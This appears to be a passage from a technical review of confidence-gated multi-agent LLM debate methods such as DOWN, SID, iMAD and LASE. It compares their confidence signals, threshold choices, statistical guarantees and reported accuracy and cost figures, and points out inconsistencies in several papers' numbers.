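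The formula for M has a problem because a log-likelihood is never above zero, so σ(ℓ) is never above 0.5. An agent that is certain of its answer (ℓ = 0) gets a mismatch of 0.5 whether it states full confidence (c = 1) or none (c = 0), and a mismatch of 0 if it states a confidence of 0.5. In the paper's easy example, whether Everest is the highest mountain, M is 0.05, which under this formula would require an average stated confidence of 0.55 or less. Replacing σ(ℓ) with e^ℓ, which converts a log-likelihood back into a probability, would avoid the problem.

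Even with that repair, M would measure consistency rather than confidence. Verma and colleagues note that M approaches zero when stated confidence and likelihood are both low. If the agents also agree, the gate skips the debate even though they are all unsure.

In a test with GPT-4 Turbo, the gate skipped debate on 58% of BoolQ questions, 43% of CosmosQA (commonsense reading questions), and 27% of a private set about products. Accuracy on the skipped questions was 82.1% for BoolQ and 73.2% for CosmosQA, while CFMAD, a system that debates every question, scored 83.6% and 74.8%. Token use on BoolQ fell from 3.7 times that of a single agent to 1.4 times. The 1.4 figure is surprisingly low, because even two opening answers should use about twice as many tokens as one.

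The full system, which also has a judge that scores debated answers three times, reached 84.9% on BoolQ and 75.5% on CosmosQA. Both figures are higher than the accuracy on skipped questions, so if they come from the same runs, SELENE did better on the questions it debated than on those it skipped (about 89% against 82% on BoolQ). In HCP-MAD, by contrast, the skipped questions were clearly easier. SELENE's gate saved computation, but these results give little evidence that it picked out easy questions.

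### iMAD: a classifier trained on hesitation

Fan and colleagues' iMAD needs only one call to decide whether to debate, but that call produces a longer response. The prompt tells the agent to answer step by step, argue against its own answer, and then confirm a choice. The agent also states its confidence in the original answer and in the counterargument. If it finds a strong case for another option, the first answer may be worth debating.

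The system then extracts 41 features from the question, the reasoning and the self-critique. They include readability scores, sentence complexity, and counts of nouns, verbs, adjectives, hedges such as "maybe", certainty words such as "definitely" and contrast words such as "however". Eleven features record only how the question begins, for instance with "why" or "how". Nine record stated confidence or the hedges, certainty words and contrast words in the response. Features from the self-critique, especially its hedges and contrast words, were among the most influential.

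A small neural network converts these features into a score p between 0 and 1, and iMAD starts a debate if p is below 0.7. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two datasets, PubMedQA (biomedical questions) and GQA (questions about images), and tested it on six others. Each training label recorded whether the single agent's answer was right, so the network learned to estimate whether a single agent can answer a question correctly.

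Another method, labelling each example by whether a debate corrected it, worked poorly because debates corrected only 6% to 9% of examples and chance affected the labels. Two nearly identical responses could get opposite labels if one debate happened to succeed and the other failed. The labels also require a full debate for every training example.

The training loss, called FocusCal, has three parts:

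FocusCal = L_AF + 6 L_CP + 5 ECE.

The first part, L_AF, is −(1 − p)² ln p for a right answer and −2p² ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. A wrong answer adds 3.7 to the loss if its score is 0.9, but only 0.06 if its score is 0.3. A right answer with a score of 0.1 adds 1.9, half as much as a wrong answer with a score of 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on wrong answers that the gate would accept without debate.

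The second part, L_CP, uses a separate hesitation score u, also from the network. It adds u² if the answer is wrong and p is above the threshold, and (1 − u)² if the answer is right and p is below it. For those wrong answers, the printed formula gives the smallest penalty when hesitation is lowest, although Fan and colleagues describe it as a penalty for overconfidence. The third part is the expected calibration error, computed over 15 groups of scores. On a set of image questions, the full loss gave 81.3% accuracy, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for any one part alone.

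The main test used Gemini 2.0 Flash on three sets of text questions and three of image questions. In the full debate, one agent defended the first answer, another challenged it, and a judge decided. DOWN used a fixed threshold of 0.8.

| Method | MedQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Average accuracy, six sets | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.6% | 86.8% | 71.3% | 81.1% | 1,324 |
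| Vote over five samples | 77.3% | 88.2% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 7,626 |
| Full debate | 81.9% | 89.5% | 76.4% | 84.7% | 5,701 |
| DOWN | 79.2% | 88.3% | 72.6% | 82.3% | 1,833 |
| iMAD | 82.0% | 89.2% | 84.8% | 86.4% | 2,053 |

iMAD had the highest average because it avoided many harmful debates. On GSM8K, debating every question would have corrected 19.1% of all answers and harmed 14.0%. iMAD debated 21.9% of the questions, made corrections on 16.2% and caused harm on 2.7%. It also debated 85% of the errors that debate could fix, compared with 28% of those it could not. The training labels did not distinguish these two kinds of error, so hesitation must itself carry some information about which errors a debate can correct.

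MMLU was the exception. iMAD scored slightly below full debate there, correcting 3.4% of the answers but skipping another 3.5% that debate would have corrected. Fan and colleagues explain that many MMLU questions are short and factual, and wrong answers to them often sound fluent and confident. The self-critique then contains few hedges or contrasts for the classifier to detect.

iMAD's measure of decision quality overstates how useful its gate is. A decision counts as beneficial if it skips a debate that would not correct the answer or holds one that does. On MMLU, 92.4% of iMAD's decisions were beneficial, but never debating would have scored 93.1%, because debate corrected only 6.9% of the answers. On GSM8K the gate was clearly useful, scoring 91.4% against 80.9% for never debating.

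The GSM8K result calls for some caution. Its gain of 13.5 points over a single agent was the largest, but the baseline was only 71.3%. Liu and colleagues measured 95.6% for the same model on the same benchmark, which leaves far less room for improvement. The two teams used different prompts and response limits (512 tokens for Fan, 2,048 for Liu), but it is not clear what caused the gap. When Fan and colleagues repeated the test with other models, retraining the classifier for each, the gain on GSM8K was 6.1 points with GPT-5 nano and 3.4 with Qwen 3.

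The token counts also look too low. iMAD reportedly generated an average of 203 tokens per GSM8K question, the same average as the plain single agent. It sent 21.9% of the questions to debate, and debates averaged 811 tokens. At that length, debates would account for 178 of the 203 tokens, leaving 25 for the initial reasoning and self-critique. The debates iMAD selected would have to be much shorter than average for these figures to be consistent.

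### Which results are comparable

Elahi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of average likelihood with stated confidence, because they measured both signals on the same models and questions. They also held the models and questions constant when comparing constant debate with debate only after disagreement.

The comparison between iMAD and DOWN also used the same models and questions, but it tested more than the signals, because Fan and colleagues tuned iMAD's threshold on validation data and took DOWN's from the original DOWN paper. They also describe DOWN's score as an average log-probability in one place and as confidence generated by the model in another, so it is unclear which signal they tested.

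Liu and colleagues ran HCP-MAD and DOWN with the same pair of models on six benchmarks. HCP-MAD averaged 82.5% with 2,137 tokens per question, and DOWN averaged 80.1% with 2,638. The systems also differed in how they debated and voted. In another test, with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, DOWN scored 70.0% on MATH-500, although each model alone scored above 86%. A poor gate can trigger unnecessary debates or skip ones that would have corrected an answer, but a drop that large suggests a problem in the debate itself or in how the team ran DOWN.

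Verma and colleagues tested SELENE and CFMAD on the same models and questions, but did not test DOWN, iMAD or HCP-MAD. None of these studies compares SELENE, iMAD and HCP-MAD with one another, so their accuracy figures cannot be used to rank the three gates.

| Signal | Access needed | Added cost before the decision | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Token probabilities | None | A long response hides one doubtful token |
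| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens or short follow-up calls | Wrong answers get high scores |
| Disagreement among samples | Text only | One call per extra sample | The model repeats its mistake |
| Agreement between two models | Text from both models | One call to the second model | Both models make the same mistake |
| Cross-model perplexity | The second model's probabilities for text it reads | One reading pass | Both models find the same error plausible |
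| SELENE's two signals | Text, token probabilities and an encoder | One call per extra agent, plus encoding | Agents agree while all are unsure |
| iMAD's classifier | Text, plus labelled answers for training | A longer first response | Fluent wrong answers show little hesitation |

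## How a threshold trades accuracy against cost

Someone has to choose a gate's threshold, whichever signal the gate uses. Raising the threshold sends more questions to debate, which always takes more compute but may not increase accuracy.

### Corrections, harms and calls

Suppose a gate handles 1,000 questions. It skips debate on 700, of which the single agent got 644 right, and debates the other 300, of which the single agent got 156 right. On its own, the single agent would score 800 out of 1,000. The debates correct 36 wrong answers and make 12 right ones wrong, a net gain of 24 answers. In general,

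gated accuracy = single-agent accuracy + corrections − harms,

counting corrections and harms only among the debated questions, as shares of all questions. Yoa and colleagues use this identity to prove that LASE beats a single agent. Their proof assumes, in effect, that interaction helps on average on the questions the gate selects, so whether LASE does better in practice depends on that assumption.

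Debating every question would add the corrections and harms among the skipped questions too. Subtracting one total from the other gives

gated accuracy − always-debate accuracy = harms avoided − corrections missed,

this time counting only skipped questions. The result for the 1,000 questions depends on what debate would have done to the 700 that the gate skipped.

| Method | Right answers | Accuracy | Model calls |
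|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 800 | 80.0% | 1,000 |
| Gate | 824 | 82.4% | 2,500 |
| Always debate, if the 700 would bring 8 corrections and 13 harms | 819 | 81.9% | 6,000 |
| Always debate, if the 700 would bring 20 corrections and 13 harms | 831 | 83.1% | 6,000 |

The gate's own results are identical in both cases, so they can't show whether skipping helped or hurt.

In LASE, a stricter threshold also makes debates longer, which the call count doesn't reflect. The system checks the leading agent's confidence again after each exchange and stops once it is high enough. When Yoa and colleagues raised the minimum token probability from 0.80 to 0.95 on MATH-500 with GPT-4.1-mini, the share of debated questions rose from 22.6% to 42.8%, and average use rose from 1,800 to 3,100 tokens per question. Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.1%. That is roughly 144,000 extra tokens for each additional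 correct answer, compared with about 1,000 tokens for a single-agent answer.

Even that small gain may be partly chance. A threshold of 0.60 gave 74.8%, better than 0.80, while debating fewer questions.

### When a debate is worth its price

At a given confidence score s, let c(s) be the probability that a debate would correct the answer and h(s) the probability that it would harm it. If the single agent is right with probability a(s), accepting its answer gives an accuracy of a(s), and debating gives a(s) + c(s) − h(s). The debate is worth holding if the difference exceeds its price:

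c(s) − h(s) > price.

The extra model calls a debate uses can be measured in right answers. If an operator is willing to use up to 100 calls to get one extra right answer, a debate that adds five calls uses the equivalent of 0.05 right answers.

In the example, debating the 300 questions gives a net gain of 24 correct answers, or 0.08 per debate, which is enough to justify the extra calls. Debating the other 700 would give a net gain of 0.01 per debate in the better case, or one correct answer for every 500 calls. In the worse case it would lose correct answers, so skipping those debates would be right even if they required no extra calls. These figures are averages over large groups, but the best threshold depends on the questions with confidence scores near it.

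Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved the corresponding rule for model cascades. The ideal cascade calls the second model when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the cost. A threshold on the first model's confidence gives the same trade-off only if the expected gain is larger for questions on which that model is less confident.

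This condition holds if the second model is equally accurate on every question. *UCCI* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its proof that a threshold minimises cost, and calls it the proof's most restrictive assumption. Debate among copies of one model is unlikely to be equally accurate on every question, because the copies tend to fail on the same ones. In the example, debate reaches 60% accuracy on the 300 low-confidence questions and over 91% on the rest.

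A threshold can still work if the net gain from debate falls as confidence rises. It works badly if the questions the model is least confident about are too hard for any agent, since debating them uses extra model calls without correcting any answers. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe a similar failure with randomly mislabelled data, where a cascade calls the larger model on questions that neither model can get right except by luck.

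A second, lower confidence threshold could exclude hopeless questions from debate. Yoa and colleagues say that LASE avoids debating questions the model knows nothing about, but their rule has no lower threshold.

### How DOWN picks its threshold

Eo and colleagues considered thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for DOWN. They picked one in four steps, using a single score that combined accuracy and skip rate.

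1. Measure the accuracy A and skip rate S at each threshold.
2. Take the highest accuracy and compute its Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate that allows for the limited number of questions. For k right answers out of N, the bound is [2k + z² − z√(z² + 4k(1 − k/N))] / [2(N + z²)], with z = 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence.
3. Compute a penalty P, which is the sum of any shortfall in accuracy below that bound and any distance by which the skip rate falls outside the range from 10% to 90%.
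4. Rescale accuracy and skip rate so that the lowest of the three values becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The score is rescaled accuracy plus rescaled skip rate minus 15P, and the highest score wins.

Their results for Llama 3.1 8B on 229 StrategyQA questions, which need several implicit steps of reasoning, show how this works.

| Threshold | Right answers | Questions debated | Rescaled accuracy | Rescaled skip rate | 15P | Score |
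|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 160 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 163 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0 | 1.19 |
| 0.9 | 164 | 116 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The best accuracy is 164 out of 229, or 71.6%, with a Wilson lower bound of 66.5%. A threshold can therefore get up to 11 fewer questions right than the best one without incurring an accuracy penalty. The penalty at a threshold of 0.7 comes entirely from its skip rate of about 95%.

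Rescaling also sets how many debates one right answer is worth, a number nobody chose directly. Across the three thresholds, accuracy varies by four answers and the number of debates by 104. The score gives both ranges equal weight, so one right answer is worth 26 debates, or 130 calls. Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 gains one answer but takes 46 more debates, so 0.8 scores higher. Adding a fourth threshold could change the ranges, and therefore how many debates an answer is worth.

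Eo and colleagues don't mention a separate set of questions for choosing the threshold, and the published scores suggest they used the test questions. Recalculating the scores for 0.8 and 0.9 from the reported test accuracies and average calls gives the published values to within 0.01. The score for 0.7 does not quite fit, because the reported average of 1.20 calls implies 9 debates. With 12 debates, as in the table, all three scores match exactly.

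Choosing a threshold on the test questions makes the result look better than it would on new ones. The bias is probably small here, because there were only three candidate thresholds and the score also counted skip rate. But DOWN's advantage is also small. It got 163 questions right at its chosen threshold, while the single agent and always debating each got 162.

### SID's threshold and vocabulary size

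Chen and colleagues found that one fixed threshold worked poorly across different models and suspected that vocabulary size was the reason. If a model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, every token would have a negative log-likelihood of log V, and the entropy would also be log V. They therefore set SID's threshold to

α log V,

where α is a number chosen for each type of model. An agent leaves the debate after its first answer if its uncertainty is at or below this value. SID measures uncertainty as the larger of the maximum negative log-likelihood and the maximum entropy, so both have to be low enough.

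Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and the natural logarithm of that number is 11.76. With α at 0.5, the threshold is half that, about 5.9, so an answer can count as confident by this measure even if it contains a token with a probability of only about 0.3%. The physics answer mentioned earlier had a maximum negative log-likelihood of 5.51, which is below the threshold, yet SID sent it to debate. Its entropy may have been above the threshold, but Chen and colleagues report only the likelihood.

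Adjusting for vocabulary size makes little difference in practice. GPT-OSS-20B's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, over 50% more than Llama 3.1's, but its logarithm is only 4% higher (12.21 versus 11.76). The choice of α matters far more. Chen and colleagues used 0.25 for models that take images, 0.5 for general text models and 1.0 for reasoning models.

At an α of 1.0, the threshold equals log V, the maximum possible entropy, so the entropy test never triggers a debate. The likelihood test triggers one only if some token had a probability below 1 in 201,088. This threshold is very permissive, since correct GPT-OSS-20B answers typically had a maximum negative log-likelihood of about 7.5.

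Chen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on 50 held-out questions. Its eight inputs are the average, maximum, first-token and second-to-last-token values of both entropy and negative log-likelihood. It outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an agent leaves the debate if the score is at least 0.9.

The two methods performed almost identically. On 800 test questions, the classifier got one more right than the fixed formula with Llama 3.1 8B and four fewer with GPT-OSS-20B. Chen and colleagues recommend the formula because it needs no training. Someone still has to choose α, though, and they don't mention setting aside separate questions for that.

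Fifty questions are also too few to check whether a score of 0.9 means 90% accuracy. If 20 answers scored above 0.9 and two were wrong, the observed error rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28%.

### Moving a threshold to new questions

A threshold chosen on one set of questions can fail on another. The confidence scores may shift, so that the same number no longer marks the same level of confidence. Answers with the same score may be less accurate in a harder subject. Debate may also correct more or fewer errors, which changes the best threshold even if the scores remain perfectly calibrated.

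*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) shows the first two problems together. It tested a classifier that reads a model's internal state and accepts answers with a score of at least 0.5. On familiar datasets, 95% of accepted answers were right. On six new datasets this fell to 88%, so the error rate among accepted answers more than doubled. The model's overall accuracy was lower on the new datasets, at 65% compared with 81%, and the scores also shifted.

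In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of change with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each multiple-choice answer by the probability of the selected option, equivalent here to its minimum log-likelihood. They aimed to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%.

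Changing the prompt made the same threshold much less accurate. For Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the threshold gave an error rate of 7.3% with the original prompt and 20.3% with a prompt to reason step by step. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of answers accepted fell from 67% to 36%.

Changing the mix of questions also caused failures. The researchers set a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. This result was partly circular because they defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, but the figure was still 31% when they used a different model's confidence to define difficulty.

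A threshold set on one benchmark can also be too strict for another. For Llama 3.1 8B, a threshold set on ARC accepted 69.5% of its ARC answers, but one set on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark, accepted only 28.8%. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the MMLU-Pro threshold accepted no ARC answers, so a debate system using either model would send every ARC question to debate.

The gate is especially fragile when scores cluster near the threshold. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) applied a cut-off of 0.90 to Qwen's answers to maths problems. With one calibration method, the highest score was 0.900015 and the system accepted 73% of the answers. With another, the highest score was 0.899516 and the system accepted none.

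DOWN's skip rates also varied widely, even though every threshold was between 0.7 and 0.9. Judging from the average number of calls on StrategyQA, DOWN skipped debate on about 57% of questions with Ministral 8B and 99% with Llama 3.3 70B. An operator can keep the skip rate steady by setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores on new questions. This controls cost and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it doesn't control accuracy.

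### Checking the skipped questions

When the gate skips debate on a question, its results don't show whether debate would have corrected the answer. Debating a random sample of the skipped questions would provide an estimate of how many corrections the gate misses. The sample has to be random because choosing answers that look suspicious would overstate that number.

Only the answers that debate changes need to be checked for correctness, because debate can't have corrected or harmed an answer it left the same. If debate changes 2% of the sampled answers, it corrects at most 2% of the sample. The gate can return either the original or the debated answers during the audit, but the audit has to record both.

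Even a small audit can rule out a high rate of missed corrections. If an audit of 100 skipped questions finds no corrections, the true rate is probably below 3%, according to the rule of three, which divides three by the sample size to get an approximate 95% upper limit. If the audit finds three corrections, a 90% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.8% to 7.6%, or 6 to 53 of the 700 skipped questions in the example.

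Measuring the net effect of skipping takes a much larger sample. In the example with 20 missed corrections and 13 avoided harms, debating the skipped questions would raise accuracy on them by one percentage point. An audit of 100 questions would estimate that gain with a standard error of 2.2 points, so it could easily show a loss instead. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 1,900 audited questions and 9,500 extra calls, which a busy system could spread over several weeks.

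An audit can sample more heavily near the threshold, where a small adjustment would change whether a question goes to debate. Estimating the overall rate then requires weighting each sampled question by one divided by its chance of selection. The same data show how the net gain varies with confidence, which the ideal rule depends on.

### Thresholds with guarantees

Research on selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough, offers ways to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The simplest guarantee limits the error rate among accepted answers. Salem and colleagues describe a standard method that tries each threshold on a calibration set of questions with known answers. For each threshold, it counts the errors among accepted answers and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true error rate that accounts for sample size. It then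 chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the allowed error rate.

In the 1,000-question example, 56 of the 700 accepted answers are wrong, an error rate of 8.0%. The 95% upper bound is about 9.9%, just within a limit of 10%. That bound is valid if someone fixed the threshold before looking at the answers. Trying several thresholds and keeping the best makes it more likely that one will look safe by chance.

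*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) handles this by fixing the candidate thresholds in advance and dividing the allowed chance of failure among them. With three candidates, the upper bound in the example rises to about 10.5%, and the threshold no longer qualifies. Another option in the paper is to choose a threshold on one set of questions and test it on another. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes a third approach, which Jung and colleagues used for model cascades. They tested thresholds in a fixed order and stopped at the first failure, so they didn't need to divide the allowed chance of failure.

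Without such a correction, Salem and colleagues' standard method exceeded the 10% limit in 11% of trials with Qwen3-4B, compared with a target of 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions. But the Clopper–Pearson bound already accounts for sample size, so the search over 100 thresholds and chance variation in the test questions are more likely causes.

Their own method sets separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions and corrects for the number of groups. It had no violations in 500 trials with Qwen3-4B, but the share of accepted answers fell from 85% to 48%. In a gate like DOWN's, that drop would raise the average from about 1.8 calls per question to 3.6.

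A limit on errors only indirectly limits missed corrections. In the example, the gate could miss at most 56 corrections, one for each wrong answer, but debate might correct only 8 of them. A more relevant guarantee would limit how much accuracy the gate loses compared with always debating. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) develops such a guarantee for neural networks that can stop at an early layer when they are confident. It limits the "performance gap risk", which is the error rate with early stopping minus the error rate of the full network. For a gate, this equals corrections missed minus harms avoided.

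One version of their method accepts a threshold if

n/(n + 1) × measured gap + 1/(n + 1) ≤ the allowed gap,

where n is the number of calibration questions. With 100 questions and a measured gap of 0.7 percentage points, the left side is about 1.7 points, so the threshold would meet a limit of 2. This keeps the gap within the limit on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version does so with a chosen probability, such as 90%. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, an allowed gap of 5 points and 100 calibration images let the networks skip about 61% of their layers under the average guarantee and 46% under the stricter one.

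Calibrating a debate gate on 100 questions would take 600 calls. If correct answers are not available, Jazbec and colleagues' method can use the full network's output instead and limit how often the early answer differs from it. This is more cautious because a difference counts as a loss even when stopping early avoided an error.

Both versions assume that the full procedure is more accurate on average than stopping early. Gemini 2.0 Flash's results on MATH-500 showed that this is not always true of debate. The Learn Then Test method avoids the assumption by testing each threshold individually. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) used it because risk did not rise or fall steadily with the threshold for many of its models and datasets.

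*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) applies risk control to debate itself. The system compares the current state of a debate with similar states from past debates to estimate a lower limit on the chance that the answer is right. If the limit is high enough, the system answers. Otherwise, it can refer the question to a person. The guarantee depends on similar states having similar accuracy.

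All these guarantees require the calibration questions to resemble the ones the system will face, so a new subject or prompt requires recalibration. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10% requires at least 29 accepted answers, even if all of them are correct, and showing that it is below 1% requires at least 299.

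## Three gated debate systems and their measured results

DOWN, SID and LASE all start by checking one agent's confidence in its answer, but they respond differently when that confidence is low. DOWN starts an ordinary debate and gives the agents a confidence score for each answer. SID starts a debate in which the agents read shortened versions of one another's answers. LASE leaves one agent in charge and brings in critics one at a time.

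| | DOWN | SID | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence signal | Average token probability of the response | Least likely token and highest entropy in the response | Least likely token and highest entropy in the final answer |
| When the gate acts | Once, after the first answer | Once, in the opening round | After each of the leader's answers |
| Response to low confidence | Three agents debate for two rounds | Three agents debate for two rounds and read shortened messages | A critic comments and the leader revises, up to three times |
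| Final answer | Vote or judge | Answers from the last round | Leader's latest answer |
| Calls for a skipped question | 1 | 1 or 3, depending on the description | 1 |
| Calls for a full debate | 6, or 7 with a judge | 6, plus extra reading passes | Up to 7 |

All three gates depend mainly on token probabilities. According to *SVR-MAD* (Jiang, Shahout and colleagues, 2026), these probabilities become unreliable when a model hallucinates.

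### DOWN: one decision per question

When a question goes to debate, DOWN attaches a confidence score to each of the three first-round answers, and each agent reads the other two answers with their scores. Eo and colleagues expect the scores to help agents identify the more reliable answers. In the earlier question about who should find sponsors, the two agents with wrong answers switched to George, which had the highest score (0.92). But the agent that had started with George switched to Amelia, which had the lowest (0.84).

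The researchers tested five models on 229 StrategyQA questions and on MuSR, a set of 756 questions about murder mysteries, the location of objects and the allocation of people to tasks. They measured cost in model calls. A skipped question takes one call and a debated question takes six, so

average calls = 1 + 5 × (share debated).

Debate adds five calls to the first one if the answer is decided by vote, and six if a judge decides it. For Llama 3.1 8B on MuSR, the average was 1.50 calls per question with voting and 1.60 with a judge, both of which imply that 10% of the questions went to debate. The table gives accuracy with voting and the debated share calculated this way.

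| Model | MuSR: single | MuSR: debate | MuSR: DOWN | Share debated | StrategyQA: single | StrategyQA: debate | StrategyQA: DOWN | Share debated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.95% | 44.56% | 45.51% | 10% | 70.74% | 70.08% | 71.18% | 31% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.06% | 48.54% | 53.71% | 10% | 67.69% | 70.74% | 68.12% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.75% | 57.32% | 57.09% | 16% | 78.17% | 79.04% | 80.79% | 64% |
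| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.33% | 59.12% | 57.80% | 0.4% | 80.35% | 80.35% | 80.35% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.93% | 58.69% | 57.76% | 6% | 78.60% | 79.91% | 77.73% | 33% |

These results come from a version of the paper in which the researchers set the thresholds by hand. In the version with the scoring rule described earlier, about 1% of the StrategyQA questions went to debate with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 24% here.

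Across the five models, DOWN averaged 54.4% on MuSR with 1.4 calls per question, compared with 53.0% for the single agent and 53.6% for constant debate. On StrategyQA, DOWN averaged 75.6% with 2.9 calls, compared with 75.1% for the single agent and 76.0% for constant debate. DOWN saved between half and three quarters of the calls compared with constant debate, with little change in accuracy. The number of calls understates the compute used by the remaining debates, because second-round prompts are longer when they include the other agents' answers.

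The result for Llama 3.3 70B on MuSR shows that something other than debate affected accuracy. An average of 1.02 calls means that DOWN debated about 3 of the 756 questions, yet its accuracy was 1.47 points above the single agent's, a difference of about 11 questions, which is more than three debates could correct. Eo and colleagues probably averaged the accuracies of the three question types, because the single agent's 56.33% doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 756. Even then, three corrections could raise the average by only about 0.4 points, since each type has about 250 questions.

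The prompt is a more likely explanation. The single-agent baseline uses a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, while DOWN's first agent gives a reason and an answer in a structured format. If the structured prompt worked better on MuSR, DOWN would have been ahead before any debate. The prompt may also explain why Ministral 8B gained 2.65 points with DOWN while debating a tenth of the questions, even though debating every question made it less accurate.

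### Starting points, corrections and harms in DOWN

Eo and colleagues also recorded how answers changed during debates on StrategyQA, using a threshold of 0.9. The counts below, out of 229 questions, are converted from their percentages. The mixed group contained GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, in a random order for each question.

| Agents | Full debate: right at start | Corrections | Harms | Right at end | DOWN: right at start | Corrections | Harms | Right at end |
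|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 181 | 1 | 1 | 181 | 182 | 2 | 1 | 183 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 185 | 2 | 3 | 184 | 183 | 7 | 1 | 189 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 183 | 4 | 4 | 183 | 177 | 3 | 2 | 178 |
| Mixed group | 179 | 9 | 4 | 184 | 185 | 10 | 9 | 186 |

Full debate among copies of one model turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong on only two to eight questions. This may be partly because the researchers set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, and at zero, copies with the same prompt tend to give nearly the same answer, which leaves them little to debate. The mixed group disagreed more, and its full debate produced a net gain of five correct answers.

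With Llama 3.3 70B, DOWN corrected seven answers and full debate corrected only two, even though DOWN held fewer debates. Skipping a debate can't correct an answer, so the extra corrections must come from differences in the debates themselves, such as the shared confidence scores, or from variation between runs.

The starting points also differ in the mixed group. DOWN started with six more correct answers than full debate and finished with only two more, so full debate improved more on its first answers.

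Removing the shared confidence scores lowered accuracy for all five models. Llama 3.3 70B answered eight fewer questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B five fewer, but GPT-4o-mini and the Ministral model each lost only one. The scores may help, although for most of the models the difference was very few answers. Even with the scores, Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.25% in this test, below the 70.74% it reached alone.

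In another experiment, Eo and colleagues added the gate to existing debate formats. With Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary debate format improved from 184 right answers to 191 while the gate skipped debate on 69% of the questions. Full debate had made only three right answers wrong in the table above, so the gate alone can account for at most three of the seven added answers. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the same format produced one fewer right answer after the gate was added. Qwen gained seven right answers in a format where one agent has to oppose the other. Without the gate, that format had made 23 of Qwen's right answers wrong and corrected only 13 wrong ones, so skipping half of the debates avoided a good deal of harm.

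With Llama 3.1 8B on StrategyQA, DOWN scored 0.44 points higher than the single agent, a difference of one question out of 229, and 1.10 points higher than constant debate, a difference of two or three questions. It avoided most of the debates without losing accuracy, but these differences are too small to establish a gain.

Voting over nine samples did better than DOWN for some models. With it, Llama 3.3 70B reached 83.84% on StrategyQA, answering eight more questions correctly than DOWN with a vote. The paper gives no separate temperature for this baseline. At a temperature of zero, the nine samples would be nearly identical, which would make voting pointless and the comparison unfair to the voting baseline.

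### SID: agents that leave and messages that shrink

Chen and colleagues describe SID's gate in two ways that don't quite match. In the prose, all the agents answer, each tests its own confidence, and the confident ones leave. Another version of the paper, *SID* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), includes pseudocode in which only one agent answers at first. If that agent's confidence is high enough, the system returns its answer without calling the others. If not, the other two agents answer and all three debate.

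If agents leave individually, the designer has to decide whether an agent that has left still counts in the vote and whether the others can read its answer. A gate on the whole question avoids both decisions, and a confident answer takes one call instead of three. Chen and colleagues' threshold experiment fits the pseudocode better, because they describe a very permissive threshold as equivalent to using one model.

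Once a debate starts, SID shortens what each agent reads in four steps.

1. The agent processes the question, its own last answer, an instruction to find disagreements, and the other agents' answers in full. It writes nothing at this stage.
2. The system scores every token in the other agents' answers by attention, the set of weights that determine how much each token draws on the others.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring fraction of tokens and extends each one to a complete clause or sentence.
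4. The agent reads the question, its own last answer and the passages that remain, and writes a new answer.

The score for a token c is

s(c) = max A(q, c),

where A(q, c) is the attention from instruction token q to token c, and the maximum covers all instruction tokens and every part of the model that computes attention. This can't work exactly as printed. The instruction comes before the other agents' answers, and in this type of model a token can attend only to earlier text, so every score would be zero. The actual program presumably puts the instruction last or measures attention in the other direction.

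The third step, which extends the selected tokens to full clauses, is essential. With Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, leaving it out reduced SID's accuracy from 46.83% to 34.50%, which is worse than a single agent. In one example, two agents disagreed about the chance that a child will inherit a recessive disorder when both parents have it. Keeping only the selected tokens produced fragments such as "the probability that each of children will bezy is1or %", and the full clauses restored the argument. Keeping 35% to 40% of the tokens before the extension worked best.

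Compression adds a reading pass because the agent has to process the full answers before the system can shorten them. It is unclear whether the published token counts include that pass. Chen and colleagues measured running time on maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B and found that SID was substantially faster than ordinary debate.

Their tests on MMLU-Pro allow the effects of compression and early exit to be separated.

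| Setup | Accuracy | Tokens relative to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 37.67% | 0.17 |
| Debate | 39.50% | 1.00 |
| Debate with compression | 41.67% | 0.73 |
| Debate with compression and early exit | 46.83% | 0.53 |

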